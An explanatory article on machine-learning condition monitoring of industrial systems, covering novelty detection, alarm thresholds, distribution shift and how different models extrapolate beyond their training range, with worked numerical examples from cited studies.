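# Machine-learning monitoring outside its training range, and the limits of novelty detection

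## What does a machine-learning monitor learn, and when is it outside its training range?

Condition monitoring uses sensors to find defects in a machine, structure or product before they cause a failure. The simplest automatic monitor sounds an alarm when a reading, such as temperature, rises above one fixed limit or falls below another. A machine-learning monitor instead uses a model fitted to past sensor data. The model learns how the readings behave, individually and together, while the system is healthy, and the monitor sounds an alarm when new readings depart from that pattern. Engineers have built such monitors for pumps, gas turbines, ship engines, satellites, bridges and production lines. These monitors can become unreliable when the system moves into conditions that the past data do not contain.

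Fixed limits are often not enough. In *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection*, Martínez Heras and Donati (2014) described a thermostat on the European satellite XMM-Newton that began to misbehave in mid-May 2009. It switched within an increasingly narrow band of temperatures, so the readings varied less than usual and stayed well inside their limits. The limit alarm did not go off until 13 July. When the two engineers later ran a learned detector over the same data, using January to March as examples of normal behaviour, it detected the change two months before that alarm.

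### Why monitors learn from healthy data alone

Most industrial systems have very few recorded examples of faulty operation, usually too few to train a classifier to distinguish it from healthy operation. Michau and Fink (2019), in *Unsupervised Fault Detection in Varying Operating Conditions*, explained that designers make these systems robust, maintenance crews replace parts before they break, and the next fault may be one that has never occurred before. Wear can also take months or years to cause a failure, so a data set that covers one year may contain no faults.

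The variety of possible faults makes the shortage of recorded ones worse. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) argue in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* that a plant with hundreds of sensors and actuators can fail in more ways than any test campaign can sample. The few faults on record seldom cover the range of possible failures, so a classifier trained on them would recognise little besides repeats of them. Martínez Heras and Donati considered this a major limitation for spacecraft, because the anomalies that disturb operations most are generally the ones happening for the first time.

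Engineers therefore model healthy behaviour instead of faults. They fit a model to healthy data, meaning data from a period when the system had no known fault, and treat departures from the model as suspicious. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this a central idea of anomaly detection.

Training only on data with no known faults has drawbacks. Ruff and colleagues point out that a machine may already have been degrading, unnoticed, during the recording, in which case the model treats some of the damage as normal. Without faults in the training data, nobody can measure during training how well the model will separate faulty readings from healthy ones. The largest drawback is that the training data must adequately represent future healthy data, an assumption that the usual methods share despite their differences, as Jensen,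 Hammershøi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction*.

### From sensor readings to a score

A study of real industrial pumps shows the whole chain. Sun, Ammann and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, worked with five pumps at two stations; the maintenance reports for four of them list leaking or replaced seals. Their model takes in one set of sensor readings and returns an estimate of what each sensor should show. For sensor $j$ the relative error is

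$$r_j = \frac{|\hat{x}_j - x_j|}{\bar{x}_j},$$

where $x_j$ is the reading, $\hat{x}_j$ the estimate and $\bar{x}_j$ the sensor's average over the training data. The anomaly score, the single number that expresses how unusual the reading is, adds the mean of these errors to the largest of them. A disturbance spread over many sensors raises the mean, and one confined to a single sensor raises the maximum. The monitor then takes the lowest score in a short window of consecutive readings, which removes isolated spikes, and compares it with a threshold derived from healthy data. Staff examine the potential faults once a day.

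Monitors differ most in how they compute a score from a reading. The pump study uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. This one compresses each set of readings to ten numbers, then expands them back to the original size. Training adjusts the network until it rebuilds healthy readings with a small squared error. Ten numbers are too few to encode arbitrary readings, so the network comes to rely on regularities in the healthy data, such as current rising with load. A reading that breaks these regularities should come back distorted, and the size of the distortion, called the rebuilding error, is the score. However, nothing in the training forces the network to rebuild faulty readings badly.

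A one-class classifier draws a boundary around the healthy readings without reconstructing them. Michau and Fink describe most methods of this kind as measuring a reading's distance from the training points and treating it as an outlier beyond a certain distance. *On Using Machine Learning to Early Detect Catastrophic Failures in Marine Diesel Engines* (2026) tests the best-known version, the one-class support vector machine, on ship engine data. It outputs +1 for readings inside the boundary and −1 for readings outside. The study notes that readings from a healthy engine working in a new condition can fall outside the boundary and set off a false failure warning, after which engineers must retrain the model on new healthy data.

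Density models estimate how probable each reading is under healthy operation. If $p(x)$ is the estimated density at reading $x$, a common score is $-\log p(x)$, so rare readings score high. One bell-shaped curve seldom fits a real machine, because the machine idles, starts up, cruises and shuts down for very different lengths of time. Apartsin and Aperstein modelled the healthy data of three industrial test plants as mixtures of many such curves, and the best-fitting mixtures had 22 to 25. They preferred density to reconstruction error because a flexible autoencoder may accurately reproduce a state that would almost never occur in healthy operation.

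The last kind of score compares a measurement with a prediction made from other variables. Engineers train a model $f$ on healthy data to predict, say, exhaust temperature from speed and power. The score is the size of the residual $y - f(w)$, where $y$ is the measured temperature and $w$ is the other variables. The marine study uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with rotational speed and power as inputs. A change in speed then shifts both the prediction and the measurement, so it does not necessarily raise the score. According to the study, this advantage holds only for new conditions that change few of the measured variables. Jensen and colleagues extend the principle to groups of sensors, predicting one type of signal, such as vibration, from the others, such as current and temperature.

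For this last kind, it helps to sort the variables first. In *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, a journal-length successor to the pump study, Sun and Fink (2025) separate the operating conditions (load, speed, control settings and weather) from the sensor measurements that respond to them. A change in operating conditions need not mean that anything is wrong, but a change in the measurements that those conditions don't explain is more suspicious.

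### Thresholds and the arithmetic of alarms

A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold, which engineers usually set from the scores on healthy data. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) reports results with thresholds at the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores on healthy validation data. Michau and Fink multiply a percentile between the 95th and the 100th by a safety factor between 1 and 2. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles of the SAFARI-1 Research Reactor* (2026) considers thresholds from the 90th to the 99th percentile and keeps the one that best balances false alarms and missed faults. Choosing a threshold this way requires labelled examples of faults, which most operators lack.

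A percentile threshold fixes the rate of false alarms in advance. A pump that reports every five minutes delivers 288 readings a day. With the threshold at the 99.5th percentile, 0.5 percent of healthy readings exceed it by construction:

$$288 \times 0.005 = 1.44 \text{ alarms a day,}$$

although the pump is sound and nothing about its operation has changed. If the readings were independent of one another, only about one day in four would pass without an alarm. An operator with a hundred such pumps would face 144 alarms daily, and Michau and Fink report that in their industry an expert checks each one by hand. At the 95th percentile a single pump would produce 14 a day. At the 99.9th it would produce one every three or four days, but a fault would then have to disturb the readings more before anyone heard of it.

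Many monitors therefore raise an alarm only if the score stays high. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a study on simulated jet engines, requires a score above the threshold in five consecutive windows. Random noise then rarely causes an alarm. If each window independently has a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, the probability that five in a row do so is about three in a trillion. However, readings from one machine are not independent. If a new load keeps the score above the threshold for an hour, twelve consecutive five-minute readings exceed it, which is enough to trigger the alarm.

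The threshold is itself an estimate. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculated how many healthy samples are needed to guarantee a given false-alarm rate. Suppose the guaranteed rate is 1 percent and the threshold is the highest score among $m$ healthy samples. The true rate exceeds 1 percent only if all $m$ samples fall in the lower 99 percent of scores, which has probability $0.99^m$. Getting this probability below 5 percent takes 299 samples. With only 150, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed at the same confidence is 1.98 percent. By the same formula, the 0.5 percent rate in the pump example needs 598 samples. The pump collects that many readings in just over two days, but the formula requires independent samples from a fixed healthy distribution, and two days of consecutive readings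 under similar loads are far from meeting that requirement. Deng states that the guarantee does not extend to a distribution shift, a change between the data used to set the threshold and later data.

Tests by Jensen and colleagues on a small brushless motor show how much such a shift matters. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Their monitor's AUROC was at least 0.86 at each of fourteen speeds taken separately, but fell to 0.68 when all speeds were pooled, because scores from different speeds did not share a common scale. A single threshold for all speeds has the same problem, so they keep a separate, slowly updated threshold for each operating condition. Even under one condition, a good AUROC does not guarantee a good alarm. One of the visual inspection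 systems that Deng examined had an AUROC of 0.974 but missed 29 percent of the small defects at its chosen threshold.

### Three meanings of "outside"

Engineers say a monitor is outside its training range when it receives data unlike the data it was trained on. "Outside" has at least three meanings here, and a reading can be outside the range in one sense but inside it in another.

The simplest test of whether a point is outside the training range checks one variable at a time. If the training data contain loads from 40 to 70 percent, a load of 85 percent is outside. The manual of GRASS, an open-source mapping program, describes such a measure for spotting novel climates. It adds up how far a point lies below the lowest or above the highest known value of each variable, so a sum of zero means that the point is within every range.

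A reading can be novel even when each of its values is within the training range. Suppose that in the training data a pump's load varies between 40 and 70 percent, and its bearing temperature rises with load from 50 °C to 65 °C, with a scatter of about 1 °C. At 45 percent load, the bearing should be near 52.5 °C. A reading of 64 °C at that load is 11.5 °C too high, more than eleven times the usual scatter, but separate limit alarms on load and temperature would not go off. The GRASS manual treats such combinations as a second type of novelty, detected with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average after allowing for the way the variables normally move together.

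A second meaning uses the convex hull of the data set, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every point. For two variables, it is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the dots on a chart. Under the definition examined in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021), prediction inside the hull is interpolation and prediction outside it is extrapolation. The odd pair above would fall outside the hull, but the test becomes less useful as the number of variables grows. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when the number of training points exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$. This result holds strictly only in the limit of large $d$, but taken at face value it means that 50 variables require about 670,000 points, or six years of five-minute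 readings, and 100 variables require some eleven trillion, or a hundred million years. Practically every reading from a heavily instrumented machine is therefore outside the hull, including those a model handles well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor indicator of how a model will perform.

The hull can also include operating conditions that are absent from the training data. If a pump has run only at 40 to 45 and at 65 to 70 percent load, the hull still includes 55 percent, a load at which the pump has never run.

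The third meaning, which avoids both faults, is that an input lies outside the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses the word extrapolation only for this case. It distinguishes this from a milder shift, in which the new data come from the same support in different proportions, as when a pump that mostly ran at 45 percent load now mostly runs at 65. Mathematical guarantees exist for the milder shift if no region has become more common than it was in training by more than a fixed factor. Outside the support no such factor exists, because the training distribution gives those inputs a probability of zero. The 45 percent and 64 °C pair is a special case that the paper calls out-of-combination, in which each value lies in its own support but the pair is outside the joint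 support.

The third meaning is the useful one for a monitor. Its training range is the region of operating conditions and sensor values that the data cover, excluding any gaps between the data. Engineers observe only a finite sample from this support, so they have to approximate its edge with a density or a distance, which they try to do with one-class and density scores.

### Novelty, fault and healthy change

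When a monitor correctly flags a reading as unlike anything in its training data, the reading is a novelty. Its cause may be a fault, which is a physical defect that the operator wants to find, or it may equally be a healthy change, such as a new product, a hotter summer, a replaced part or a higher load. Martínez Heras and Donati set out to build an anomaly detector and concluded that they could not. They wrote that a new behaviour is "either an anomaly or it is nominal in a new way", and they left the flight control engineers to decide which it was.

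The second possibility is common. For *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024), engineers annotated years of data from two missions. Of 844 marked events, about 148 were anomalies and about 690 were what the benchmark calls rare nominal events, such as planned manoeuvres, resets and calibrations. Standard detectors are likely to flag these when they first occur. The same kind of event can belong to either group. A reset, for example, is nominal if the ground team commanded it and an anomaly if nobody did, which can be checked in the command log.

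For example, a pump's monitor might learn from healthy data at 40 to 70 percent load, and the operator might later raise the load to 85 percent. Conditions can be familiar or new, and the pump can be healthy or faulty, which makes four cases.

| | Healthy pump | Faulty pump, e.g. a leaking seal |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions (40–70% load) | Low score, apart from the false alarms built into the threshold | High score and a true alarm, if the fault disturbs the readings enough |
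| New conditions (85% load) | Score uncertain; if high, a false alarm | Score uncertain; if low, a missed fault |

Engineers set the threshold using healthy data from the familiar range and design the monitor for the situation in the upper row. In the lower row, the score mixes the effect of the load with the effect of any fault, which can cause false alarms or hide real faults. Jensen and colleagues ran a comparable test on a 5.5-kilowatt electric motor with one broken rotor bar. An autoencoder that used a single type of sensor and was trained on healthy data at all five load levels reached an AUROC of 0.98 at 75 percent load and 0.68 at full load. When the training data covered only the idle and 25 percent levels, the AUROC fell to 0.43 and 0.24, so at full load the healthy motor usually received a higher score than the broken one. With the same limited training data, predicting each type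 of signal from the others raised the figures to 0.87 and 0.61, though the full-load result was still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

In their study of a fleet of gas turbines, Michau and Fink named the two difficulties behind the lower row. The first is whether the function the monitor learned still holds in new conditions. If it does, the monitor can predict what a healthy pump would show at 85 percent load, and a departure from that prediction points to a fault. If it does not, the monitor can at best report that the conditions are new. How useful that report is depends on the second difficulty, which is whether anyone can tell from the novelty if it is a fault.

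## Why does a learned function carry no guarantee beyond its data?

A monitor trained on a pump at 40 to 70 percent load still returns an estimate when the load reaches 85 percent, but nothing in its training guarantees that the estimate is right. Michau and Fink (2019) attributed this difficulty to the local transformations that many learning tools apply to data to make different kinds of reading easier to separate. They wrote that it is very hard to prove that such a transformation still makes sense for values outside those used in training, and called robust extrapolation "a largely unsolved problem". Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, still describe mathematically guaranteed extrapolation by deep networks as unsolved.

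A function small enough to check by hand shows the problem. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so $\text{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Two such units can approximate a curve:

$$f(x) = \text{relu}(x) + 2\,\text{relu}(x-1).$$

Suppose the true relation is $x^2$ and the training data run from 0 to 2. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is active, and $f(x) = x$. Between 1 and 2 both are active, and $f(x) = 3x - 2$. The function equals $x^2$ at 0, 1 and 2, and is at most 0.25 too high in between. Above 2 no further unit switches on, so $f$ continues along the line $3x - 2$. It gives 7 instead of 9 at $x = 3$, and 28 instead of 100 at $x = 10$.

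More units improve the fit only where there are data. If straight pieces of width $h$ meet the curve $x^2$ at their ends, the largest error between the ends is $h^2/4$. With twenty equal pieces between 0 and 2, this error is 0.0025, a hundredth of the error with two pieces. The last piece has a slope of 3.9, so extending it to $x = 10$ gives 35.2, while the true value is 100. However many pieces one adds, the slope at the edge stays below 4 and the value at $x = 10$ stays below 36.

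In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with trained ReLU networks of fixed width. Raising the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052, but increased the number of usable bends only from ten to twelve, the most a network of that width can have. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places within the range.

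### How common models continue past their data

A ReLU network of any size behaves like the small example. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula within each. A straight path away from the data eventually enters its last region, and from there the output follows a straight line. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves this for networks of any depth. The slope depends on the direction of the path.

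"Eventually" could mean far beyond any load a pump will ever reach. However, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the straight line usually begins almost at the edge of the data. They fitted lines to the predictions of many networks outside the training range, and the lines always accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation. They also proved a version of the result for two-layer networks, in an idealised setting where the network is infinitely wide and training proceeds in infinitely small steps. If $v$ is a direction from the origin and $t$ the distance travelled along it, then for any further step $h$

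$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v\, h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $\beta_v$ is a fixed slope for that direction. The difference between the actual slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks at least in proportion to $1/t$. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, extended the result to any number of layers.

Networks built from tanh units extrapolate differently from ReLU networks. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends, so once the input is large enough, increasing it further barely changes the output of the first layer. Ziyin and colleagues proved that a tanh network therefore levels off to a constant. They also trained both kinds of network on four simple functions, with data between −5 and 5. Outside that range, the outputs of the ReLU networks diverged towards infinity and those of the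 tanh networks levelled off. When trained on a sine wave, both fitted the training points but failed to continue the wave beyond them.

The shape of a single unit can be a misleading guide to how a network extrapolates. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, grows without limit on one side and flattens to zero on the other, but Rocha and colleagues measured a GELU network whose output diverged in both directions.

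Decision trees assign one constant value to each region of inputs, so their predictions stay flat beyond the data, as *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) notes. The marine diesel monitor described earlier uses a random forest of such trees. At engine speeds above any in its training data, such a forest keeps predicting the exhaust temperature it learned for the highest speeds in that data.

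A Gaussian process is a regression method that predicts from similarity to the training points and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Before any data arrive, the user chooses a prior mean $m$ and a prior variance $v$, which describe what to expect when nothing is known. Take the simplest case, a single noise-free training point with value $y_1$, and let $d$ be the distance from it to a new input. With the usual bell-shaped measure of similarity, the prediction and its variance are

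$$\mu = m + w\,(y_1 - m), \qquad \text{variance} = v\,(1 - w^2), \qquad w = e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}.$$

The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. At one length scale, $w$ is 0.61 and the training point still has a strong influence. At three, $w$ is 0.01, so the prediction and variance have practically returned to $m$ and $v$. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) illustrates this "mean-reversion" with fifteen points from a sloping line plus a cosine. Away from the points, the prediction returns to zero, the prior mean, although the line keeps rising. Robust extrapolation in that example would require the user to choose a non-zero mean function or a measure of similarity that does not fade with distance, and that choice would determine how the prediction continues beyond the data.

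### Deep networks that drift towards a constant

Deep networks with many inputs, such as images, often drift towards a constant too. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, identified this constant as the best prediction one can make without looking at the input:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(c, y_i),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the correct answers in the training data and $L$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. If the penalty is the squared error, $c^*$ is the average of the correct answers. For an ordinary classifier it is the share of each class in the training data.

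They trained networks on eight data sets of images and text, then tested them on data that differed from the training set to varying degrees, such as blurred faces, sketches, and product reviews by other users. To measure the difference, they trained a separate small model to distinguish the new data from the old. The more reliably this model distinguished them, the closer the networks' predictions came to $c^*$.

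In their explanation, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant. Training aligns the weights with a few patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the added constants determine most of the output. In the networks they examined, those constants alone produced an output close to $c^*$.

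The drift toward $c^*$ is a tendency with known exceptions. When Kang and colleagues tested a digit classifier on images deliberately altered to mislead it, its predictions moved away from $c^*$. The same happened when they added speckled noise to the photographs given to a network that estimates age, although blurring the same photographs had produced the usual drift. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and they suspect that it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. They do not yet know which kinds of departure from the training data cause the drift.

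This result need not conflict with the straight lines that Xu and colleagues found, which can grow without limit, because the two mostly concern different departures from the training data. Xu and colleagues moved the input further and further out along a ray, as happens when a load or a speed exceeds its old maximum. Blur, new drawing styles and rotation change the pattern in an image while its pixel values stay within their usual limits. Both can occur in monitoring, the first when a pump runs faster than before and the second when the lighting changes under a camera over a production line.

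These continuations can differ widely. For example, the power a centrifugal pump draws rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Suppose several models fit this relation perfectly on data spread evenly between 40 and 70 percent of full speed. For simplicity, assume each model begins its characteristic continuation right at the edge of the data.

| Continuation above 70% speed | Typical of | Power predicted at 85% speed | Power predicted at 100% speed |
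|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | ReLU networks | 56% of full power | 78% |
| Constant at the edge value | Decision trees and, roughly, tanh networks | 34% | 34% |
| Average of the training data | Gaussian processes far from their data, deep networks that drift | 18% | 18% |
| Actual draw of a healthy pump | | 61% | 100% |

The straight line comes closest, but a healthy pump at 85 percent speed still draws 9 percent more power than the line predicts. A monitor that scores the difference could raise a false alarm. It could also miss a fault that cut the power draw by 8 percent, because the reading would then be close to the prediction.

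The Gaussian process at least indicates that its prediction is uncertain, but the amount of uncertainty comes from the prior variance, which is an assumption. If an engineer sets the prior standard deviation to the scatter of the training values, about 8 percent of full power, the true value at full speed lies ten standard deviations from the prediction.

### When a network extrapolates correctly

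A straight-line continuation is right if the true relation is a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved this for the same idealised two-layer networks, provided the training data also extend from the origin in every direction, meaning that their support contains a connected set that every ray from the origin meets. As the number of training points grows, the network then converges to the true function everywhere, including far outside the training range.

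Their experiments supported the second condition. With a linear target, the error outside the range was small when the data covered all directions, but much larger when one variable stayed fixed or when some variables took only positive or only negative values. Fixed variables are common in industrial data. If a cooling valve stayed at one setting throughout the recording, the data contain no information about its effect, and a network's prediction after someone moves the valve is arbitrary. Missing combinations cause the same problem. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Data from a pump whose temperature always rose with its load have a similar gap.

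The networks generally failed to extrapolate nonlinear targets, including quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which bends at the origin but is straight along every ray from it.

Other designs let networks extrapolate more kinds of relations. Wu and colleagues studied networks that multiply the outputs of their layers together. Outside the training data, these networks follow polynomials instead of straight lines, and a network of degree two can match a quadratic target exactly if it is given suitable training points. Ziyin and colleagues built networks from units of the form $x + \sin^2 x$ and proved that, with enough units, these networks can approximate any well-behaved periodic function over the whole number line.

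These designs work when the built-in form fits the relation, and that fit can be easy to lose. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated a quadratic function well, but four-layer ones did not, because the additional layers produce higher powers.

Another approach limits how large predictions can grow outside the data, without trying to find the right form of the function. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside a layer to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step keeps the output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input moves from the data. In experiments, it also curbed the runaway growth of ordinary networks. A bounded prediction can still be wrong. For example, a bounded network must eventually fall short of $x^2$,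 which grows without limit.

### Why data inside the range cannot settle the matter

Every model above has some continuation built in. One might hope that enough training data would correct a wrong one, but the way networks learn leaves little room for that. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, start from a 2020 theorem by Pedro Domingos about models trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error. For squared error, with infinitely small steps, the prediction after training is

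$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \frac{2}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^T \big(f_t(x_n) - y_n\big)\,K_t(x, x_n)\,dt.$$

Here $f_0(x)$ is the output before training, and $f_t(x_n) - y_n$ is the model's error on training example $n$ at time $t$. The factor $K_t(x, x_n)$ is a measure of similarity that is large if the same small change to the weights would move the outputs for $x$ and $x_n$ together. The prediction for a new input is the untrained output plus a weighted sum of corrections learned at the training points. The formula does not include the true value at $x$. Guo and colleagues derive versions of it that hold on average for several training methods used in practice, and argue that a network fails on the parts of a relation that its learned similarities cannot express.

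Even a perfect learning method would face this difficulty, because data from a limited range fit many laws. In the example from the previous section, a pump's bearing temperature rises by half a degree per percentage point of load and reaches 65 °C at 70 percent. If that rise continues, a healthy bearing reaches 72.5 °C at 85 percent load. But if the cooling system reaches its capacity at 75 percent, and the temperature then rises by two degrees per point, a healthy bearing reaches 87.5 °C at 85 percent. Readings below 70 percent load fit both laws equally well, so ten more years of them would not help to choose between the two.

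Usually, competing laws differ a little inside the range as well, and then the amount of noise matters. Aguilar and colleagues put a limit on what such data can reveal. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be two candidate laws. One of them generates $n$ independent readings $y_i = P_k(x_i) + \eta_i$, where the inputs $x_i$ come from the training range, which they call the window. The noise $\eta_i$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Averaged over the training distribution, the root-mean-square difference between the laws is at most $e$. A test $T$ is any procedure that takes the readings and names one of the two laws. Their Proposition 1 states that

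$$\min_{k \in \{1,2\}} \Pr\big[\,T \text{ names } P_k \text{ when } P_k \text{ is true}\,\big] \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,e}{2s}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The minimum on the left is the worst-case success rate. Using it rules out trivial procedures, such as always naming $P_1$, which is right whenever $P_1$ is true and never otherwise.

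With $n = 100$ readings, a difference of $e = 0.01$ and noise of $s = 1$, the argument of $\Phi$ is $10 \times 0.01 / 2 = 0.05$, and $\Phi(0.05)$ is about 0.52. In the worst case, the best possible test is therefore right about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Reaching 95 percent requires an argument of at least 1.645, and therefore about 108,000 readings. A pump that reports every five minutes would take more than a year to produce that many, even if the noise in successive readings is independent. If the laws differ by only 0.001, it would take about a century.

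To prove the bound, it is enough to limit the average of the two success rates, because the worst-case rate cannot exceed it. For fixed inputs, the problem is to decide which of two normal distributions with equal spread produced the readings. By a classical result in statistics, the best test has an average success rate of exactly $\Phi(S/2s)$, where $S^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the two laws at the $n$ inputs. On average, $S^2$ is at most $n e^2$. Because $\Phi(S/2s)$ rises more and more slowly as $S^2$ grows, its average over random inputs cannot exceed its value at the average of $S^2$, which gives the bound.

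The limit applies to any procedure that uses only readings from the window, including comparing training errors and cross-validation, the usual way of choosing between models, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data and scores each candidate on it. The bound is restrictive only while $\sqrt{n}\,e$ is small compared with $s$. If the two laws differ inside the window, the bound approaches 1 with enough precise data and no longer excludes anything. An engineer can then distinguish the laws, provided somebody has thought of both. For the two cooling laws, $e$ is zero, so the success rate stays at 50 percent for any $n$.

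### The sine experiment

Aguilar and colleagues tested how much the choice of continuation matters on a familiar function. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units to predict $\sin x$ from $x$, using noise-free data with $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Its error was 0.3 percent in this range and 155.9 percent between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. These percentages give the average error relative to the average size of the true values, so outside the training range the network did worse than a model that always answered zero, which would score 100 percent. They then trained an identical network with the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ as input instead of $x$, and its error was 0.3 percent in both ranges.

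The periodic features help because $x$ and $x + 2\pi$ have the same sine and cosine. Every pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ is a point on a circle, and the training data already cover the whole circle, so each later input falls among familiar points. But using these features amounts to assuming that the process repeats. The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of the sine,

$$x - \frac{x^3}{6} + \frac{x^5}{120} - \frac{x^7}{5040} + \frac{x^9}{362880},$$

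never differs from the sine by more than 0.007 inside the window. At $3\pi$, where the sine is zero, the polynomial is close to 796. Measured against the polynomial, the predictions of the network with periodic features had an error of 99.8 percent outside the window.

The experiment contains no noise, so Proposition 1 places no useful limit on it, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. In principle, the data are enough to distinguish the sine from the polynomial, but standard methods still often chose wrongly. In 300 trials on the sine with four candidate sets of features, cross-validation picked periodic features 81.3 percent of the time and polynomial features in the other 56 trials.

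The problem was clearer in a test with several periodic inputs. When the features had a frequency 10 percent too low, the error inside the training range was 0.004, compared with 0.008 at the correct frequency, but the error outside the range was about thirty times as high as at the correct frequency. Anyone who chose the frequency by its fit to the training range would have picked the wrong one.

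### Pretrained models

A model already trained on many data sets might extrapolate correctly. Aguilar and colleagues tried two such models on the sine without changing their weights. TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data, had an error of 226.2 percent outside the window when given $x$ and 0.1 percent when given the sine and cosine columns. TimesFM, a time-series forecasting model, had an error of 8.9 percent with the plain series and 1.0 percent with the periodic columns added.

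TimesFM did far better on raw data than the network trained from scratch, probably because its pretraining biased it towards repeating patterns. When the researchers generated the data from the Taylor polynomial, TimesFM still forecast something close to a sine wave. The forecast was within 9.5 percent of the sine but had an error of 99.8 percent against the polynomial that had produced the data. An engineer who applies a pretrained model to a new machine is therefore relying on an assumption the model learned from somebody else's data.

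Even the right features are not always enough. Another experiment used noisy data from $x^2$ between 1 and 2. The exponential $4^{x-1}$ equals $x^2$ at both ends of that range, but at $x = 10$ it is 262,144, while $x^2$ is 100. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of $x$ and $y$ continued $x^2$ up to $x = 10$ with an error of 3.2 percent, while TabPFN had an error of 85.4 percent with the same logarithms. Logarithms compress the new inputs but leave them outside the old range, and TabPFN's predictions stay within the range of the training outputs.

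Real measurements gave a similar result. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on 1,881 planets that orbit their stars at less than half the distance between the Earth and the Sun. The network predicted how long an orbit takes from the planet's distance and its star's mass. Its error was 6.9 percent on planets in that range and 79.0 percent on 481 planets further out. On the distant planets, a straight line in the logarithms, the form of Kepler's third law, had an error of 3.8 percent, while a network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9 percent. Both the features and the type of model have to suit the true relation, and physical knowledge is one way to choose them.

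A few readings from just outside the training range can distinguish between candidate functions that no number of readings inside it can separate. Aguilar and colleagues recommend keeping a strip of such data out of training and picking the candidate that predicts it best. In the 300 sine trials, this method chose the periodic features every time. Suppose an engineer takes five readings from the bearing, spread between 75 and 78 percent load, with a scatter of 1 °C. The two cooling laws differ there by 2.6 °C in root mean square, and by the researchers' formula the best test picks the right law with a probability of about 99.8 percent. The strip has to include loads where the laws differ, so one covering only 70 to 75 percent, where they are identical, would not help.

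### The objection from high dimensions

An argument by Balestriero and colleagues seems to undermine all this. If extrapolation means predicting outside the convex hull of the training data, networks with many inputs do it nearly all the time, and they work. The researchers confirmed this on standard image collections, using random selections from the 512 numbers with which the pretrained network ResNet-18 represents each image. With ten numbers, at least 90 percent of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With thirty, only 14 percent of handwritten digits did, and at most 1 percent of the photographs in two other collections. Since networks classify such images very well, the researchers concluded that there is not necessarily any need to avoid extrapolation.

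The argument is sound as a criticism of the hull, but it does not make a monitor's predictions at new loads any safer. In the image collections, test and training images come from essentially the same distribution, so the error on a held-out sample fairly estimates the error on further images of the same kind, whether or not they fall inside the hull. If a plant has never run above 70 percent load, a load of 85 percent does not come from the training distribution. No held-out sample of the old data contains such a load, so nobody has measured the error there.

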